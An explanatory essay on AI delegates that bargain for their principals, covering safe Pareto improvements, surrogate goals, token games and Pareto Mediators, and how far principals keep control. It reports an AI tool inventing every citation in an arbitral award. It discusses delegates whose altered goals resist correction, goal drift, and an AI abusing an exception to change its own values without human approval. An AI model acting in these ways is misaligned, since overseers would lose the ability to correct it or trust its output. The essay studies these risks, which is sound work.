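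In April 2026, Quebec's Superior Court annulled an arbitration award in a healthcare dispute because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), an AI tool had invented every legal citation in the award, and this was the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. The court allowed arbitrators to use AI for assistance, but not to let it drive the decision. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports that the parties had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

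According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, the court annulled the award because the arbitrator had handed over part of his authority. It did not accept an error of law as a reason for annulment. A party that agrees to binding arbitration may therefore have to abide by a wrong decision if the procedure was correct, and the same could apply to parties whose AI mediator follows its announced rule.

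The AI arbitrator helps decide who is right about a past dispute, whereas a mediator in a game makes its members' moves under a rule they can study beforehand. The parties to an arbitration can't use such a rule to calculate what they would gain or lose by joining. A party that declines the AI arbitrator faces ordinary arbitration, so, as with the Pareto Mediator, the party isn't punished for declining.

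Controlled experiments have tested AI in a mediator's more familiar role of helping people find common ground. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained a system to write statements that groups of people with different political opinions could endorse, and to revise them after criticism. The experiments had 5,734 participants. People preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups' views often moved closer together. But the statements did not commit anyone to act, so participants had little to gain by misrepresenting their views, unlike the buyer who pretends that a good worth 100 to it is worth only 20.

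## Whether principals keep control

Even if both sides can verify every promise, a principal may give up some control by making one. How much it gives up depends on what "control" means, and the main proposals rely on three different meanings:

- *Loyalty*: the delegate shares its principal's preferences and acts on them competently. Sourbut and colleagues define control in this way.
- *Protection*: the principal never ends up worse off than it would have by default. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI), as Oesterheld and Conitzer define it, guarantees this.
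- *Authority*: the principal can still decide, refuse and withdraw. McAleer and colleagues have this in mind when they write that a voluntary mediator preserves autonomy.

No scheme passes all three tests without conditions:

| Scheme | Loyalty | Protection | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered instructions | No | Yes, if delegates play similar games alike | The principal can refuse, but the other side may punish refusal |
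| Surrogate goal | No | Yes, if the delegate gives in as often as before | The principal can act alone, but can't easily reverse the change |
| Token game | Yes | Yes, though sometimes only on average | The principal can refuse beforehand, but must carry out the result |
| Default remapping | Yes | Yes, if the defaults don't depend on the agreement | As for token games |
| Renegotiation program | Yes | Yes, if nobody punishes or exploits the offer | The principal chooses its program alone, but can't step in once it runs |
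| Pareto Mediator | Only in the moves that delegates submit | No, only compared with the submitted moves | The principal can decline, at a cost if its rivals join |

### The alignment score of an altered delegate

In the Demand Game, two countries send commissions to settle who gets a desert. Aliceland tells its representative, Alice, to value an unarmed clash at −3, although the clash is worth 1 to the country. Sourbut and colleagues' measure of individual alignment shows how far this instruction moves her preferences from her principal's. The following calculation, which appears in neither paper, covers the four unarmed outcomes. It subtracts the mean from each list of payoffs, then divides the list by its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squares), which is one of the choices the measure allows.

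| Alice, Bob | Aliceland's payoff | Rescaled | Alice's payoff | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, demand | 1 | 0 | −3 | −0.80 |
| Demand, refrain | 2 | 0.71 | 2 | 0.53 |
| Refrain, demand | 0 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Refrain, refrain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |

The distance between the rescaled lists is √(0.80² + 0.17² + 0.71² + 0.27²) ≈ 1.12, so the score is 1 − 1.12/2 ≈ 0.44. Alice would score 1 with Aliceland's true payoffs. A delegate whose preferences were uncorrelated with Aliceland's would score about 0.29, so changing a single number has moved Alice's score closer to that delegate's than to a loyal delegate's.

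Yet if the delegates play similar games the same way, Aliceland is no worse off than by default in any of the four outcomes. A perfect score doesn't guarantee this protection. If both countries disarmed their commissions and changed nothing else, Alice would still score 1, but Aliceland could end up worse off than by default.

The score also depends on which outcomes are included. Counting all 16 outcomes of the original game, Alice scores 0.87 if she values the other 15 as her country does. Neither figure predicts harm to Aliceland within the agreed game. A low score is more useful as a warning about what might happen outside that game, where nothing ensures that Alice's unusual preferences still serve her country.

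Altered goals also make a delegate harder to supervise. Suppose Bob demands the desert and Alice gives way. This is her best reply under the payoffs in her instructions, where giving way brings 0 and a demand brings −3, but her worst under Aliceland's true payoffs, where a demand would have brought 1. A parliament that judged Alice by results would conclude that she was incompetent, and correcting her would break the agreement.

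Token games avoid this problem, because the delegate keeps its principal's own payoffs and its alignment score stays at 1. But the principal gives up authority, because it loses the right to back out. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token games, the parties commit to real actions for each token result, and a lottery may choose among those actions. In the seaway dispute, this may oblige a country to announce a full claim while the other's navy occupies the whole seaway.

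### When an altered goal outlives the dispute

Suppose the two countries later disband their armies for good, then dispute a second desert. If both commissions acted on their countries' true payoffs, they would both demand it, and each country would get 1. But if Bobbesia has updated Bob's instructions and Alice still dreads an unarmed clash, she gives way, so Aliceland gets 0 and Bobbesia gets 2. Aliceland may be unable to correct Alice, because the instruction that reassured Bobbesia in the first dispute is binding. An expiry date, or a clause limiting the instruction to one named dispute, would prevent this if the parties thought of it in time.

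A goal can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that the goals of agents that work unsupervised for long periods may gradually shift, with only subtle effects on behaviour. Even slight drift could undermine altered instructions, because a commission that became slightly less averse to a clash might start to demand every time.

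Surrogate goals create a further problem, because a delegate that really cares about the surrogate has reason to protect it. In Baumann's example, Alice's delegate treats the creation of a certain platinum sphere as being as bad as her death. Suppose, as before, that Bob demands 10, that the delegate gives in 60 per cent of the time, and that it counts the sphere as a loss of 100. Alice loses 6 on average from a threat to create the sphere, but the delegate counts the average loss as 46, the same as for a threat against her life. The delegate would therefore pay up to 46 to make such threats impossible, for instance by lobbying for a ban on the spheres. If it succeeded, the money would be wasted and Bob would go back to threatening Alice's life, which would raise her average loss from 6 to 46.

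Oesterheld and colleagues looked for related side effects when they gave language models the surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned. They worried, for example, that a model might waste resources campaigning against art installations in which people burn banknotes to protest against capitalism. Some of their test scenarios used the word "threat" in another sense, as when a bush fire threatens a house full of money. Their three-step procedure had the fewest side effects because the model that makes the decision receives the original text, with no mention of surrogate goals, unless the first step detects a surrogate threat. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the researchers had to include ordinary and pointless threats in the training examples to keep the model's responses to those from changing too.

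These tests covered separate decisions, so they are weak evidence about how an agent would behave if it held a surrogate goal for months and could make plans to protect it.

### Smaller changes to the delegate

In an *override design*, the principals leave their delegates' goals unchanged and agree to replace certain outcomes. Alice decides whether to make an armed demand, as she would by default. If Bob decides to make one too, software or officials outside the commissions replace the resulting war with an unarmed clash. Because Alice is never given a strange goal, no such goal can persist after the dispute.

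A loyal delegate that knows about the override will always demand, because a clash no longer hurts its country. The design therefore works best if the delegate doesn't know whether an override applies to its decision. Keeping the delegate unaware is easier here than in designs that alter its goals, because it sees only the original game. But the principal has to withhold information from its own delegate, and a capable AI system might guess that such an agreement exists.

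Another option is to change only how the delegate bargains. DiGiovanni points out that an agent can get the benefit of a surrogate goal without broadly changing its preferences. It only needs a bargaining policy that makes it as likely to give in to a threat against the surrogate as to an equally credible threat against the real goal. Alice's delegate could follow such a policy without caring about spheres at any other time, so it would have no reason to lobby against them. The policy could also apply only to counterparts that have signed an agreement, leaving dealings with anyone else unchanged.

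Changing only the delegate's bargaining policy may be harder to make credible than giving it a surrogate goal. A delegate that doesn't care about the sphere loses nothing if Bob makes it, so it will stop giving in if it can reconsider its policy. Something other than the delegate's own goals therefore has to hold it to the policy. The principal must choose between a surrogate goal, which the delegate may pursue too widely, and a bargaining policy, which it may want to abandon.

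Oesterheld and colleagues mention a variation that changes the delegate's response to real threats instead. If the delegate becomes less willing to give in to threats against the original goal, threateners have a positive reason to target the surrogate goal. But a threatener who doesn't understand surrogate goals may threaten the original goal anyway. If Alice's delegate gives in to threats against her life 50 per cent of the time instead of 60, her average loss from such a threat rises from 46 to 55. The variation therefore lacks the protection that an ordinary surrogate goal offers when threateners ignore it.

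### Rules against unapproved changes of values

Developers have good reason to forbid an AI system from changing its own values without human approval, since it might otherwise pursue goals that nobody intended. DiGiovanni, whose agenda sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans, uses such a ban to illustrate how a sensible precaution could accidentally rule out SPIs. If a war between AI systems wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a change, and a surviving system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception when the new value is a surrogate goal and the system has no way to consult humans. He expects this to add very little risk of misalignment.

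In this extreme example, the exception would hardly help the human principals, who would already be dead. It would help them more if a system lost contact with them during a dangerous negotiation. As worded, though, it wouldn't apply if they were reachable but too slow to answer, which seems a more likely problem when AI systems bargain at high speed.

The exception could also be abused, because the AI system itself would have to judge whether both conditions hold. It could call an unwelcome new goal a surrogate, or make little effort to reach anyone. An opponent could cut the connection and then press the system to adopt a "surrogate" that suited the opponent. Nobody could review the change until contact returned, and by then the system might have bound itself or a successor. The agenda says that measures to keep SPIs available could have "large and negative off-target effects". This risk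 is one reason the Center plans to focus its tests of AI models on narrow, clear-cut mistakes.

Approval in advance would avoid most of these problems. A developer could specify one surrogate goal, the kinds of threat it covers and the date it lapses, and forbid every other change. This would comply with the original ban. It would also suit DiGiovanni's view that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. Humans are more likely to be available to give approval at that stage. But advance approval wouldn't help with threats the developer failed to foresee, which are the cases where an exception would be most useful.

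The conflict arises only for schemes that change what the system values. Token games and renegotiation programs don't change its values, so a developer who doesn't want to allow exceptions can still use them where the other side can verify them.

### Whether a principal can refuse or withdraw

A principal may be free to reject an agreement and still be worse off for rejecting it. Oesterheld and Conitzer's programs respond to any mismatch with an armed demand, so Aliceland gets at most 0 if it declines the SPI. In the original game's symmetric equilibrium, it would average 0.75. If Bobbesia's instruction fell back on the original game instead, Aliceland could refuse without loss. The theorem about SPIs holds with either response because it compares the SPI with default play, not with the consequences of refusing.

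The right to withdraw has to end at some point. Suppose Aliceland could leave the agreement after seeing both moves. If Alice refrained and Bob demanded, Aliceland would get 0 by accepting the result and 1 by withdrawing and making its own unarmed demand, so Bobbesia would not sign. A right to withdraw before the commissions begin does much less harm, if withdrawing returns both sides to the original game. Since the SPI is at least as good for both, neither has reason to leave unless circumstances have changed. That is also when a principal most needs the right. One side could still threaten to leave to get a better settlement.

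Mediators seem to leave principals more control, since each player decides for itself whether to join. McAleer and colleagues consider them a natural fit where a reliable administrator already exists, as in markets on managed platforms or computer networks that communicate through routers. But in these settings, a firm may feel pressure to join if all its rivals have.

For example, suppose that three firms compete for 12 customers. Acting alone, each wins 4. If exactly two firms join a Pareto Mediator, it can coordinate their sales to win 5 customers each and leave only 2 for the third:

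| Firms that join | Customers per member | Customers per outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 4 | 4 |
| Two | 5 | 2 |
| Three | 4 | – |

Joining is never worse than staying out, and it is better once one rival has joined, so all three firms can be expected to join. The mediator then can't improve the outcome for any of them, because it must leave each member with at least 4 customers and there are only 12. Each firm still has 4 customers, but would now lose half of them if it left alone. If the platform then charged each firm a fee worth one customer, each would be left with the equivalent of 3. All three would be worse off than without the mediator, but none would want to leave alone, because it would have only 2 customers. Two firms could avoid the fee and regain their customers by leaving together, since a mediator with a single member changes nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz's strong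 mediated equilibrium excludes cases like this, in which a group gains by leaving together.

When the total is fixed, whatever the members gain comes from the outsider. The Pareto Mediator in this example therefore minimises the outsider's payoff by maximising its members' total. This makes it almost the same as a Punishing Mediator, although it isn't designed to punish anyone. The right to decline is worth more where cooperation creates new value and leaves outsiders alone. In McAleer and colleagues' restaurant experiment, the Pareto Mediator treated the bookings of customers who declined as fixed and gave its members only the remaining tables.

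A designer could make this a general rule by requiring that no outsider get less than it would have under the submitted moves. In the example with three firms, the mediator could then never change anything. That seems right for a market where the mediator only moves customers from one firm to another.

McAleer and colleagues also suggest that mediators could preserve more autonomy by letting players join during a game as well as at the start. More chances to leave would give each principal more authority. But in Ivanov and colleagues' ten-round experiment, players who could leave after each round achieved about half as much cooperation as players who had to stay to the end.

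### Harm to outsiders and help for bad actors

None of the three meanings of control covers people who have no delegate in the game. In the seaway dispute, the two countries gain because joint control of the whole seaway is worth more to them than control of the disputed part. If some of that extra value came from tolls on other countries' ships, the agreement would still be an SPI, even though the shipowners would be paying for part of the gain. One could extend the definition by treating everyone affected as a principal, so that nobody may end up worse off, but far fewer agreements would then qualify. An agreement to end a price war, for instance, would not, because customers would face higher prices.

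The principals may themselves have bad aims. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* acknowledges that a surrogate goal doesn't stop a victim from losing resources to extortion, and that a malicious agent could use those resources to become more powerful. This is because surrogate goals are meant to keep threats as attractive as before. In the example with the sphere, Alice's surrogate goal protects her life, but Bob still collects 6 on average from each threat and can spend it on threatening somebody who has no surrogate goal.

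The same is true of AI systems with harmful goals. DiGiovanni notes that a misaligned system has no clear incentive to sabotage research on SPIs, because SPIs make all parties better off. This is reassuring for the researchers, but it also means the system would gain from the agreements they develop. People who want it weakened have to weigh that gain against the damage an open conflict with it would cause.

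Baumann suggests combining surrogate goals with other measures against extortion. Such measures must not make the surrogate less attractive to threaten than the real goal. Suppose that police reduce Bob's average gain from threatening the sphere from 4 to 3 but can't detect threats against Alice's life. He then goes back to threatening her life. If the police detect both kinds of threat equally well, he has no reason to switch. If they reduce his average gain from each kind of threat by more than 4, he does better to make no threat.
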